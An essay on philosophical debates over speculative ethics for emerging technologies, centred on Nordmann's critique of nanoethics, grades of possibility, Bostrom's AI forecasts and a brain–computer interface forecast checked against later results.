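# Philosophical defences of speculative ethics for emerging technologies

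## The critique that the defences answer

Speculative ethics is ethical reasoning about technologies that do not exist and may never exist. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, used the term as a criticism. He charged ethicists who wrote about nanotechnology with treating improbable inventions as though they were already coming, and he thought this did real harm. Several philosophers disagreed. They held that people may reason about unproven technologies, and sometimes must, but they gave quite different reasons, and a reason that justifies one kind of speculation may not justify another. The dispute began over molecule-sized machines, but it also bears on the study of AI takeover, a scenario in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human will.

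### Nanotechnology and what people expected of it

Nanotechnology is the study and manipulation of matter at the scale of molecules, usually measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Between about 2000 and 2007 people used the word for two enterprises with little in common. Most of the researchers were doing materials science, making very small particles and new materials. Some of their work was already in products on sale, and Adam Keiper, an editor of the journal The New Atlantis, listed cosmetics, stain-resistant clothing and antibacterial food containers in *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (2007). The US government coordinated its research through the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which dates from 2000 according to the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). Keiper put the government's spending at about $1.4 billion a year.

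The other enterprise was molecular manufacturing, a proposal to build products atom by atom with programmable nanoscale machines. Eric Drexler first described it in detail in the 1980s. Enthusiasts pictured a factory the size of a microwave oven that would turn raw material into a laptop computer, and machines small enough to repair damaged cells inside the body. According to a paper in the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), people hoped that Drexler's "assemblers" would end global warming, greatly extend human life, solve every energy problem and allow the colonisation of space. Drexler believed that all this required no new science, only an engineering project on the scale of the moon landings.

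Drexler proposed that these machines copy themselves so that there would be enough of them. Ball explains in *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* that each machine would assemble another like itself from surrounding atoms. Since Drexler designed his machines mostly in diamond, they would need carbon, which they could get from sugar, wood or people. This gave rise to the "grey goo" scenario, in which runaway copying machines consume the living world. Keiper reported that by 2007 specialists regarded grey goo as passé, and that the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, run by two men, was worrying instead about an arms race in nanotechnological weapons. Officials at the US National Science Foundation also predicted that biology, computing and cognitive science would converge at the nanoscale and make radical human enhancement possible, with new senses, expanded minds and perhaps no natural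 limit to life.

Very little of the radical programme rested on experiment. A small group of researchers worked on it with calculations and computer models, and it had received no federal research money. A committee of the National Research Council examined its feasibility, and the Foresight Institute, which Drexler and colleagues had founded to promote the field, summarised the findings in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. According to this summary, self-assembly could produce simple materials and devices, but nobody had demonstrated it for complex ones, and it was very difficult to predict how reliable such manufacturing would be.

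Ethicists came to the subject early because others asked them to. Mnyusiwalla, Daar and Singer (2003), in *Mind the gap*, reviewed the literature and found hardly any serious work on the ethical, legal and social implications of nanotechnology. "As the science leaps ahead, the ethics lags behind," they wrote, and they warned that the lag could derail the technology. Companies had reason to fear this, because Europe had recently rejected genetically modified food. Congress required by law that part of the federal nanotechnology budget pay for research on societal and ethical concerns, including the enhancement of human intelligence. With this money available, a field called nanoethics soon formed. The writing it drew on also caused early unease. López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, argued that writers on nanotechnology were using the narrative devices of science fiction to get from what was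 technically possible to what they promised.

### The if-and-then

Nordmann objects to "if-and-then" sentences, which begin with a merely possible technology and end with a consequence that supposedly needs attention now. One example is that if engineers could connect brains directly to machines, then mental privacy is under threat. Another is that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, then we must prepare for global abundance and reorganise our economies. The technology looks improbable in the first half of each sentence, but by the second half it has become something to prepare for.

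His clearest example is life extension. If we could ever conquer natural ageing and become immortal, he says, we would face the question of whether withholding immortality is tantamount to murder. He calls this conditional true and perfectly legitimate, and one can accept it without believing that immortality is achievable. But in the speculative version, he says, it becomes the claim that anyone who questions whether biomedical research can bring about immortality within some relevant period is complicit in murder. That claim easily leads to a present duty to support the research, however unlikely it is to succeed.

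The second sentence leaves out the "if" about the technology, which is what Nordmann means by "foreshortening" the conditional. It also turns a question into an accusation. That accusation is against someone who merely doubts a forecast, whereas the original conditional was about someone who withholds a working treatment from the dying.

Whether anyone argued this way is less clear than the example suggests. Nordmann quotes Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research against ageing, who said he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing one by defeating ageing. De Grey equates two ways of saving a life there without accusing sceptics of anything, and the foreshortened sentence is Nordmann's own wording.

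### Three complaints

The case against speculative ethics rests on three premises, and a defence that answers one of them may leave the others standing.

1. Foreshortening presents remote possibilities as foresight.
2. Ethical concern is scarce, and ethicists waste it on incredible futures.
3. Questions about radically altered humans are unintelligible, because we can judge only from our own historical situation.

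Nordmann supports premise 1 with cases from what he calls a cursory review. A Guardian article predicted that people would routinely use memory enhancements and brain implants within 30 years, and argued that this was not far-fetched because other people were predicting stranger things. Other writers based their predictions on Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip, which they extended to the whole history of technology. Nordmann finds that many of the cases confuse physical possibility, meaning whatever the laws of nature allow, with technical possibility, meaning what humans could actually build.

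The most instructive case comes from the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on devices that let totally paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices transmitted 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, and the minutes suggested that "a similar rate of progress" might bring them close to natural speech by 2020. The forecast depends heavily on what "a similar rate" means. If the devices gained the same number of bits every year, they would reach about 173 bits a minute in 2020, or some 22 letters at eight bits per letter. If they kept improving twentyfold every four years, they would reach about 1.4 million bits a minute, or nearly 180,000 letters, far more than anyone could speak or follow. Natural speech falls between these two speeds, but the data give no reason to predict that speed rather than any other.

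Nordmann's own objection is that no existing trend leads from controlling a device by effort to communicating thought, because a thought has content, and it is not clear that scientists have made any progress in locating such content in the brain. This is a fair reply to people who promise mind-reading, but it seems not to apply to the minutes, which forecast only a speed. A patient who could spell as fast as other people talk would be conveying her thoughts even if no one had found them in her brain.

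Nordmann also thinks that defenders of enhancement make it look inevitable by blurring it into ordinary technology. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had described agriculture, plumbing and clothes as attempts "to transcend our nature". Nordmann answers that they instead made the world manageable for people who stayed as limited as before. A lever, for example, lets a weak person move a heavy object without making her any stronger. If he is right, the history of tools offers no precedent for a technology that would remove human limits, and advocates who cite that history still have to show that such a technology is coming.

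Nordmann criticises the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord in a similar way. They had suggested that a bias towards the status quo explains much of the opposition to enhancement. Under their proposed test, someone who would resist both raising and lowering human intelligence seems to believe that it is now at exactly the best level, and ought to say why. Nordmann objects that this shifts the burden of proof onto people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future (he makes the same charge against Bostrom's remarks on AI). His objection is weaker here, because the test concerns whether greater intelligence would be good to have, and one can ask that without any view on whether anyone will produce it.

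Premise 2 is an argument about opportunity cost. Ethicists and the public they address have limited attention, so time spent on immortality is taken from other topics. Nordmann names several that he thinks get too little attention: smart environments full of radio tags and sensors, new materials that could matter as much as plastics did, and above all the brain implants that surgeons already use. But the premise also requires attention to be transferable, so that a philosopher who gave up on immortality would turn to radio tags rather than to another remote subject or to nothing. Nordmann does not show this, and he offers no measure of how much attention either sort of topic receives.

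Premise 3 is the most philosophical of the three and has had the least influence. Part of it concerns how an ethicist who asks what the future will bring could judge the answer. She might appeal to a fixed human nature, but human beings have always changed along with their tools. She might use present values, but the question itself assumes that the present will no longer apply. She might claim that people today know what is good for people tomorrow, which is paternalism, or she might refuse to judge at all. Nordmann finds all these positions untenable and concludes that the question was a bad one to start from.

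The rest of premise 3 concerns imagination. Nordmann holds that it is strictly impossible to imagine ourselves as something other than we are. We therefore cannot tell whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, who might start fighting if there were a crowd of them. So advocates of enhancement stop thinking about whole persons and think instead about a list of separately adjustable functions, such as strength, speed, intelligence and lifespan. They can then debate whether to enhance these functions, but in Nordmann's view they are discussing a technical system rather than a human being.

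Premise 3 differs from the other premises in two ways that matter for any reply. It does not depend on probability, because if we cannot understand what it would be to become radically different, knowing that the change is certain would not help. It also applies to far fewer cases. Grey goo would destroy people without altering them, and molecular manufacturing would give recognisable human beings a very strange economy. Questions about those futures may be premature, but they are intelligible enough. Premise 3 is also in some tension with the life-extension example, where Nordmann called the opening conditional legitimate. He could perhaps reply that mortals who ask whether to withhold immortality are asking about their own conduct, and need not imagine being immortal. But the same reply would exempt a fair amount of the enhancement debate from premise 3.

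### What Nordmann would have ethicists ask

Instead of asking "what will the future bring?", Nordmann proposes that we ask why we should *now* accept this or that promise of a technological future. A vision of the future is then a claim that somebody is making on the present. One can ask how credible it is, whether it solves a problem that people acknowledge, and what it implies is wrong with us as we are. The ethicist can judge the claim by present values because it is made in the present. Nordmann welcomes improbable scenarios as thought experiments, so long as nobody takes them for forecasts. He also exempts climate change projections from his critique because he thinks they rest on established trends.

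Nordmann's example of a technology that raises ethical questions without any need for a forecast is deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that act directly on the brain. Ethicists had been fascinated by the idea of getting thoughts out of the brain, but this device produced effects inside it. It let patients with tremors or severe depression resume a nearly normal life at the flick of a switch, and it could change mood as well as movement. Nordmann compares it to a very small lobotomy and asks what becomes of self-determination when a person's state of mind depends on a remote control, even one that she holds herself.

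It is harder to say which promises deserve the effort. Near the end of the paper, Nordmann suggests looking at whether a vision underwrites research that somebody currently funds. This test is easy to apply, but it would include funded fantasies and miss dangerous technologies until somebody funded them. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, written by a physicist who met Nordmann at a working group near Edinburgh, records other proposals of his. He wanted historians and statisticians to examine the claim that technology grows exponentially, and a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. The National Research Council's committee did something close to the latter, but its call for experiments left the matter open. When a reality check neither confirms nor dismisses a vision, as can happen, ethicists must still decide how much thought to give it.

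### The plea for less speculation

By 2009 nanoethics was no longer scarce. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) counted a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. They saw a new gap, because the ethics was now ahead of the science. They attributed this partly to demand from visionary promoters, who were the first to call for ethical study of their predictions because a philosopher who discusses a technology lends it credibility. Ethicists, they argued, had responded with too much speculation.

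Nordmann and Rip's main target was an argument from precaution in the 2007 collection *Nanoethics*. Its editors had argued that even if advanced nanotechnology was a remote possibility, "its scenarios appear so disruptive that they merit consideration", and that it was better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores what else the same effort could have achieved. In their first example, ethicists were debating the privacy of thoughts while largely overlooking what deep-brain stimulation could do to personality. In their second, ethicists worried that nanomedicine would diagnose diseases that doctors could not treat, although it was doubtful that more data would improve diagnosis at all. Meanwhile, remote monitoring was about to change how patients dealt with doctors and hospitals. The examples are plausible, but two cases cannot show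 that speculative work displaced too much other work across the whole field.

They recommend modest remedies. People who make promises on behalf of nanotechnology should have to answer for the quality of those promises, and ethicists should study particular nanotechnologies, such as antibacterial surfaces or smaller semiconductors, rather than a single all-powerful one. They also grant that ethics has to involve speculation, and their commentary does not include Premise 3. Their remaining complaint, about misleading forecasts and misplaced effort, is easier to accept than the 2007 position. It is also easier to satisfy, since an ethicist could do so by labelling her scenarios honestly and not spending too long on them.

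Keiper attacked nanoethics as a discipline, arguing that bioethics had grown up around medicine that existed, whereas nanoethicists were studying machines that might prove impossible. Patrick Lin, director of the Nanoethics Group, replied in the letters pages of The New Atlantis that governments plan for terrorist attacks without knowing what form they will take, and that it is better to do ethics too early than too late. The comparison is imperfect, because planners already know that terrorists exist. Keiper answered that premature ethics can also be dangerous, because it can lead to policies that encourage harmful uses of a technology or hamper good ones.

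Defenders of speculative ethics have given four main replies to the critique:

- The value at stake in a possible future matters more than its likelihood, and a rule against speculative scenarios would, as Roache (2008), in *Ethics, speculation, and values*, argues, exclude some of our most important ethical projects.
- Imagined cases clarify values, including some that, according to *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines*, might otherwise go unheeded.
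- Precaution requires attention to improbable dangers when the harm would be grave enough.
- Technologies are easiest to shape early, at the research stage, where Brey (2012) concedes that reflection on consequences may be wholly speculative.

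## What may be inferred from an unproven premise

The complaint about foreshortening is that people drop the "if" and reason from an unproven premise as though it were established. Defenders of speculative ethics can accept that this sometimes happens, but they have to show that ethicists can avoid it and still draw useful conclusions from an unproven premise.

One of Nordmann's own examples suggests that people can discuss a speculative technology without treating its premise as true. In 2004 the philosophers James Moor and John Weckert wrote that somebody might one day wirelessly tap a person's brain without her knowledge, and that reading her thoughts might be difficult but detecting signs of anger or sexual arousal might be rather easy. Nordmann grants in a footnote that they raised this in a "highly qualified hypothetical manner". He found much less care at a 2006 conference, where lawyers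 and data protection experts discussed whether brain images need privacy protection on the assumption that the most extravagant claims of neuroscience were true. Both groups discussed the same subject, so the fault must lie in how people handle the premise.

### Five grades of possibility

People call a technology "possible" when they mean very different things, and an argument that needs one kind of possibility often has only another. It helps to separate five grades:

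- **Conceivable:** someone can describe it without contradiction.
- **Physically possible:** no law of nature forbids it.
- **Technically possible:** humans could actually build it.
- **Plausible:** present evidence gives some positive reason to expect it, such as a working part or a known mechanism.
- **Probable:** the evidence makes it more likely than not.

Whether humans could build something is a fact about the world, but its plausibility depends on what people know at the time. An invention can therefore look plausible for decades and then prove impossible to build.

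A thought experiment needs only a conceivable case. Descartes imagined a demon who deceives us about everything we perceive, which tests whether the senses can give us certainty even though nobody believes in the demon. But a conceivable machine may be too large for the universe to contain. Nordmann borrows an example from the philosopher Alasdair Urquhart, about a program that succeeds at Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Such a program exists as a mathematical object, since one could define it as a list with a good reply to everything the questioner might have typed. But with 30 symbols to choose from, the number of different texts of 500 characters has 739 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. An argument about what machines will do therefore could not rely on the list, though an argument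 about the nature of minds might.

Showing that a thing is physically possible is enough to answer someone who says it can never exist. Bostrom (2000) argued in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that the software for human-level intelligence must be possible in principle, because human brains already have such intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a law of nature rules it out, but it does not show that humans could build such a machine, since some things that exist in nature, such as stars, may be beyond our ability to make.

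If humans could build a technology, ethicists can reasonably ask whether they should. But engineers' ability to build it is not enough reason to predict that it will spread. Engineers built a supersonic airliner in the 1960s, and airlines carried passengers on it from 1976 but stopped in 2003 because it was unprofitable.

The difference between plausible and probable matters most to people who are waiting for a technology. *No Future for Nanotechnology?* (Nordmann, 2008) mentions a 2004 brochure in which the US National Cancer Institute envisioned a cure for cancer by 2015. If nanotechnology could plausibly improve cancer treatment, that was a fair reason to fund research, but not to let patients expect a cure by a given year. In 2006, Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen's Health Research Group objected that such promises were insensitive to patients' hopes and fears.

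It is reasonable to plan on a probable outcome, but not to assume that it will happen whatever people do, because its probability often depends on their choices. Nordmann criticised a Guardian article on human enhancement for making that assumption. Its headline said there was no "stop-button", and until its last lines the article treated future technology as an irresistible force of nature, although it depends on who invests in it and who decides to use it.

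### What follows from an "if"

Another of Nordmann's examples, which comes from the futurologist Ian Pearson among others, is that if machines come to act more and more on their own, then we need to change the criminal law to hold them responsible. Even if this is true, it implies nothing about what a parliament should do this year, just as "if the house is on fire, call the fire brigade" gives nobody a reason to call now. To get from "if A, we ought to do B" to a present duty, one has to add a claim about A. The claim need not be that A is certain, or even probable, but it must give some reason to take A seriously beyond the fact that someone has mentioned it.

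Part of the confusion is that the same sentence can express two different pieces of advice. One is "if A happens, do B then". This is a plan, which costs almost nothing to hold, and it can be correct even if A never happens. The other is "because A may happen, prepare now". This makes a demand on the present, and it needs at least three further premises:

1. A has a chance of happening that is worth attending to.
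2. Waiting until A is closer would be worse than starting now.
3. People already know enough about A for their preparations to help.

An argument that relies only on the word "may" and has none of these premises is a mere possibility argument. How large the chance must be depends partly on the stakes, so several defenders turn to expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability).

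The second premise is weak in Pearson's example, because legislatures can amend a criminal code within a few years and machines that seemed to deserve punishment would probably not appear overnight. It is much stronger for a smoke alarm, which is useless unless someone installs it before the fire. The third premise is easy to forget. An ethicist may be right that a technology is coming and that there is little time, but still have no idea what would help, since that can depend on details nobody knows yet.

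The first premise is harder to satisfy than it looks when the "if" contains several steps. Nordmann quotes an official US brochure of 1999 on nanotechnology, which introduces the claim that "nanobiology" will enable people to live longer, observes that longer lives will mean more people, and asks how many more the Earth can sustain. For the worry to come true, all of the following must happen:

1. The research produces treatments.
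2. The treatments lengthen life considerably.
3. Enough people receive them to raise the average.
4. Birth rates do not fall by enough to make up for it.
5. The additional people are more than the Earth can support.

If a chain has five steps and each has a probability of 0.8, given the steps before it, the probability of the whole chain is 0.8^5, or about 0.33. If each step has a probability of 0.3, it is about 0.002. So a reader who finds every step fairly likely should still think the conclusion is probably false, and a reader who finds every step rather unlikely can treat it as remote. The brochure gave no probabilities. It moved from a "claim" about longer lives to what longer lives "will mean", which the sociologist Arie Rip called the "reification of a possible future".

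This calculation can also understate the probability of an outcome, because it covers only one route to it. If four independent routes led to the same outcome, each with a probability of 0.33, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 0.8. With probabilities of 0.002 each, it would still be only about 0.01. Showing that one detailed story is improbable therefore does not show that its ending is improbable. Defenders who list many routes also have to check that they do not all depend on the same doubtful step.

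### Bostrom's big assumption

Nordmann's last example of foreshortening is about AI. In a 2006 chapter, Bostrom wrote that it seems at least as unwarranted to assume that AI is impossible, or will take thousands of years, as to assume the opposite. He added that anyone whose scenario for 2050 contains no human-level AI is "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". He concluded that it is important to consider that people may build intelligent machines within 50 years.

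Nordmann calls this an "inference from lack of certainty to equiprobability". He compares it to the creationist's demand that schools teach creationism because biologists cannot prove evolution absolutely. He says that people who wanted the public to worry about global warming had to produce evidence, whereas Bostrom treats the lack of a disproof as enough reason to take AI seriously.

Nordmann is right that the inference he describes would be a bad one, because ignorance alone cannot determine a probability. If ignorance made outcomes equally likely, the probability of an outcome would depend on how we divided up the future. Human-level AI by 2050 would have a probability of one half if we counted two outcomes, that it arrives by then or that it does not. The probability would be one quarter if we counted four: arrival by 2050, between 2050 and 2100, after 2100, or never.

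It is less clear that Bostrom reasons this way. He says that two *assumptions* are about equally unwarranted, which is different from saying that two outcomes are equally likely. A doctor who has not examined a patient's leg is not justified in saying that it is broken or that it is not, but it does not follow that the chance of a fracture is 50%. The phrase "could well turn out to be false" implies a real chance of human-level AI by 2050, but not a specific probability.

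The passage has a different weakness, which Nordmann does not mention. Bostrom rejects the view that AI is thousands of years away, then ends with a possibility 50 years away. Someone could agree that thousands of years is too long and still expect AI to take two centuries. Moving from the first claim to the second requires evidence about the next 50 years in particular.

Bostrom had offered some in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, which contains almost the same passage. He took estimates of the brain's processing power ranging from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The best supercomputer then managed about 10 million, and IBM was planning one for around 2005 that would exceed a billion. If computing power doubled every two years from then on, he calculated, the best supercomputer would reach even the highest estimate before 2019. This date depends on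 IBM delivering on time. Starting from the best machine of 2000 instead, the same calculation gives about 2027, still long before 2050.

Software was the harder part, and Bostrom offered only what he called "general plausibility-arguments". One was that neuroscientists might learn enough about how the brain learns for engineers to build a system that could be taught like a toddler. The other was that tiny machines might take a frozen brain apart and record every connection, so that a computer could simulate it. The second route makes one disputed technology depend on another, because it requires the molecular machines that the nanotechnologists were arguing about. Bostrom described this route as more "science-fiction-like". He also admitted that the history of AI was full of broken promises, but argued that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s could not have succeeded because their computers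 were weaker than a cockroach's brain.

This evidence, though uneven, makes human-level AI by 2050 more than conceivable. "Plausible" seems a fair word, although nothing in the article shows that it was probable. Bostrom himself concluded about as much, writing that "in the absence of evidence, we should not rule out either alternative", and that there was no warrant for dismissing the possibility.

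Nordmann's side has a similar difficulty, because ignoring a possibility altogether means treating its probability as close to zero, which is also a claim about the world. Biologists can dismiss creationism because they have a great deal of evidence for evolution. Nobody in 2007 had comparable evidence that human-level AI would not exist in 2050, so Nordmann's comparison with creationism fails.

The burden of proof depends on what someone is asking for, so perhaps it is a mistake to assign it to one side in general. Someone who wants a new law or a large budget should have good evidence that the technology is coming, but asking planners to include one more scenario for 2050 is a much smaller request and can reasonably rest on less evidence.

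### Why climate forecasts are exempt

Nordmann does not want to forbid every argument about the future, and climate change is the case that he allows. It is worth asking what earns it the exemption, because a good answer would separate responsible speculation from the other kind. Nordmann mentions several features at different points of his paper:

- People took care to establish that the warming trend was real, or at least highly plausible.
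- The forecasts assume no new capabilities and no scientific breakthroughs.
- The outcome follows, in a physical model, from conditions that humans have already created.
- The debate is about whether the trend will continue and how to stop it, and not about how to live in the world that would result.

The trend cannot be enough by itself. When Nordmann wrote, the number of transistors on a chip had been doubling regularly for about 40 years, and he still thought it might be about to hit a "brick-wall". If he replied that people had measured global temperatures more carefully, or for longer, his distinction would depend on the length and quality of the record, which are matters of degree.

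Nordmann's rule against breakthroughs is clearer, but it excludes too much. Under this rule, physicists in early 1939 would have had to wait before taking the atomic bomb seriously, because there had been no nuclear explosions from which to extrapolate a trend, and a bomb required several things that nobody had ever done. But they had good reason to take it seriously, because they had just learned that a uranium nucleus can split and release energy, and they could begin to calculate what a chain reaction would do.

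The bomb does have the third feature, or something close to it. A mechanism led from known facts to the outcome, and experimenters could test parts of it. This seems to be the most useful part of the exemption. For any scenario, we can ask whether someone can trace a path to it from present conditions, and which parts of that path anyone has checked. Climate science does very well by this standard, and immortality by nanorobot did badly in 2007. The philosopher Seth Lazar's "technological horizon" (the possible worlds we can reasonably understand from present technology and institutions) seems to set a similar limit. But scenarios meet this standard to different degrees, so it cannot supply the sharp line between speculative and legitimate ethics that Nordmann's criticism suggests.

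The fourth feature concerns how people use a forecast. Nordmann's example is the claim that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if warming continues as it has. This is a poor forecast, since the sea rises by only millimetres a year and much of the country already lies behind dikes. Nordmann accepts the claim anyway, because people who hear it turn back to the present and ask whether the trend is real and what they can do about it. This is sensible advice about how to use a scenario, but an ethicist could follow it even if the scenario were very improbable. Nordmann adds that no one is calling for ethical reflection on life in a world under water, but people on low-lying islands, who may have to decide where to go, have good reason to want it.

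### Grunwald's explorative philosophy

If some forecasts are more plausible than others, someone has to judge how plausible each one is. Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, made this the main point of his answer to the critics. He had already proposed "vision assessment", which means examining people's claims about a technological future before anyone debates its ethics.

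Nordmann describes three ideas of the future that Grunwald finds in such claims. The prognostic idea is that the future is already fixed and we can only find out what it is. The shaping idea is that the future is open and our decisions make it. The evolutionary idea is that nobody can predict the future, but the past limits how far anyone can steer it. Grunwald asks people to state which idea they are using, without saying which is correct, because "we must prepare for what is coming" means little until we know whether the speaker thinks we could prevent it.

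He still thinks, however, that people who have to act must assume they can shape technology to some extent. He argues that the prognostic idea leads to an absurdity, because "if an optimal prognosis were possible, it would have no use". A perfect forecast of a fixed future could not help anyone change it. An ethicist should therefore read most forecasts as including the unstated condition "unless we do something else", which foreshortening removes along with the "if".

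The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that people don't find a catastrophe credible while they think of it as one scenario among several. So he proposes "enlightened doomsaying", which treats the catastrophe as our fixed future and describes it vividly enough that people act to prevent it. He points to the nuclear arms race, where the prospect of mutual destruction by accident may have pushed governments towards arms control. This foreshortening is deliberate, and it may sometimes work. But it would work equally well for a catastrophe that was never going to happen, and those who hear the warning can't tell the difference. In the nuclear case, the weapons already existed, so nobody had to overstate the evidence that they were possible.

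In 2010 Grunwald applied his approach to the dispute over speculative nanoethics. He concluded that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided that ethicists examine the quality of the knowledge behind an imagined future and do not present their reflections as applied ethics, the branch of ethics used to advise people on actual decisions. He thought that early work of this kind belongs to what he called explorative philosophy, the study of what an imagined future means, what it implies about human beings, and how much anyone knows about it.

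The first condition answers the complaint about foreshortening. The ethicist may discuss a remote possibility, but she must say that it is remote and how she knows. To do this, she has to separate the forecast's evidence from its assumptions. The workshop minutes on brain interfaces, for instance, contain two measurements of speed, an assumption that progress would continue at "a similar rate", and a date. The measurements were good, but the assumption was vague, and the date depended almost wholly on it. An ethicist could have reported this in a few lines and then discussed what fast brain interfaces would mean for patients.

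The second condition is more doubtful. Grunwald is right that nobody can advise on the use of a device without knowing what the device will be. Brey similarly separates research, where people study basic techniques and may know nothing about future applications, from development, where they design particular devices. But some present decisions depend on speculative futures. A government has to decide now whether to fund research on molecular manufacturing, and an ethicist who helps it decide is surely doing applied ethics, even if most of her premises are uncertain. It would be better to say that her advice can be no firmer than the knowledge behind it.

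### A forecast that came due

The brain interface forecast is easier to assess than most others in this dispute because its date has passed. Nordmann thought that the hope of near-natural speed by 2020, recorded in the minutes, implicitly relied on Moore's Law. The arithmetic supports him. At eight bits a letter, the 2006 speed of 40 bits a minute was five letters, or about one word, a minute. Natural conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so the speed had to grow 160-fold in 14 years, doubling about every 23 months. That is close to the usual pace of Moore's Law, and only about half as fast as the devices had improved between 2002 and 2006.

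It did not happen by 2020. Until then, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, people with implants communicated by steering a cursor or clicking on letters on a screen. Researchers then began to record from the parts of the motor cortex that control the face and mouth, and to work out which words a person was trying to pronounce. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* describes an early system of this kind, with which a man who had had a stroke produced a median of 15.2 words a minute, about a quarter of them wrong. In 2023 two groups reported much faster systems in the same issue of *Nature*. One reached 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and the other 62 with a vocabulary of 125,000.

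*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) followed one man who used a brain–computer interface at home. He was 45 when he joined the trial and had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, software estimated which speech sound he was attempting, and a language model assembled the sounds into likely words. Over nearly two years he used the system for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, kept a full-time job, and communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. He had previously managed between six and seven words a minute, either through an expert interpreter or with a mouse he moved with his head.

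| System | Words a minute | Share of conversational speed |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling device, 2006 | about 1 | under 1% |
| Early speech decoder | 15.2 | 10% |
| Home use, Card and colleagues | 56 | 35% |
| Research system, 125,000 words | 62 | 39% |
| Research system, 1,024 words | 78 | 49% |
| Natural conversation | 160 | 100% |

Accuracy and ease of use matter as well as speed. When the man read out prompted sentences and made sounds as he tried to speak, the system got more than 99% of the words right at about 31 words a minute. When he only mouthed the words, which tired him less, he reached about 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5%. In his own conversations, he rated 53% of sentences as completely correct at first, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly correct. The system also needed wires through his skin, a cart of computers and about 20 minutes of daily setup by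 his carers. He could still move his eyes, his neck a little and some muscles of his face, whereas the minutes were about people who could move nothing, so for them the forecast remains further from coming true than the table suggests.

The forecast was wrong about the date, and six years later the best systems had reached between a third and a half of the predicted speed. But speed did increase greatly, as predicted, and a cautious reader in 2006 who expected patients to gain only a few more letters a minute would have been much further off. Speed has doubled roughly every three years since 2006, though a curve drawn through these figures would be misleading, because most of the gain came from the change of method.

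This change of method partly supports Nordmann. He had said that no current trend led from controlling a device by concentration to anything like speech, and the spelling devices did not develop into speech; researchers had to use a different method. Someone who extrapolated from the two measurements had no reason to expect that change, so their prediction was fairly close to the truth but lacked good grounds. But people often find a new method when an old one reaches its limit, and a sceptic who says only that the present method will not reach the goal has not considered that possibility.

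Nordmann's other reason, that scientists had perhaps made no progress in locating the content of thoughts in the brain, has held up less well. It may still be true, but the decoders don't need to locate that content. They detect the commands that would move the lips and tongue, and the listener supplies the meaning, as in ordinary speech.

The devices have since come a little closer to reading thoughts. In June 2026 surgeons implanted a wireless device from the company Paradromics in a 68-year-old woman whose speech most people could not understand. According to Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak*, the device also worked when she only imagined speaking. A scientist at the company told News India Times, in *She lost her voice*, that its recordings allow researchers to distinguish attempted, imagined and heard speech. These are a company's statements about its first patient, and imagined words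 are only a small part of what goes on in the mind. They do show that detecting some inner speech was closer to being possible than Nordmann supposed.

One case cannot settle whether extrapolation is generally reliable. This one has some value as a test because Nordmann chose it in 2007, as an example of bad reasoning, before anyone knew how it would turn out. But it does not support the predictions of immortality or grey goo, which were not based on a working device, or the forecasts about enhancement. Nordmann remarked that if the trend continued, everyone would be able to communicate faster than before by 2025, and this has not happened. These implants restore some speech to people who had lost it.

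In 2006, then, it was fair to call speech-like speed by 2020 "plausible". Two measurements and a working device justified more research and some thought about the consequences, but were far too little to justify telling a patient to expect it. Some thought about privacy, for example, would have been useful. Nordmann had listed the threat brain interfaces pose to it among his examples of the if-and-then. Card and colleagues built a decoder that ran continuously in the background and saved its recordings to train later versions, and they gave the man a "privacy mode" that he could switch on when he did not want to be recorded.

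## Scarce attention and the argument that value matters more than likelihood

An ethicist can avoid foreshortening by stating her assumptions honestly, but her work still takes time she could have given to something else. Nordmann's second complaint was that ethicists squander scarce ethical concern on incredible futures. Hansson makes a narrower version of this complaint in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* He accepts far-fetched cases in moral philosophy where there is good reason to think a theory should hold even in extreme circumstances. He finds them harder to justify in applied ethics, and he thinks they can do harm there if they draw attention away from urgent issues.

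The philosopher Rebecca Roache had replied to the complaint in 2008. She thinks people should direct scarce attention to wherever it does the most for what is valuable, which may not be whatever is most likely to happen.

### Roache's argument

Roache's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If ethicists may not consider scenarios that seem too speculative, scientific progress will go without ethical guidance.
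2. The same restriction would rule out some of our most important ethical projects.
3. So the issue of speculation is a "red herring", and ethicists, scientists and others should concentrate on maximising what is most valuable.

She uses "ethicists" to mean anyone whose job is to decide how to prepare for future science, so her argument applies to funders and regulators as well as philosophers.

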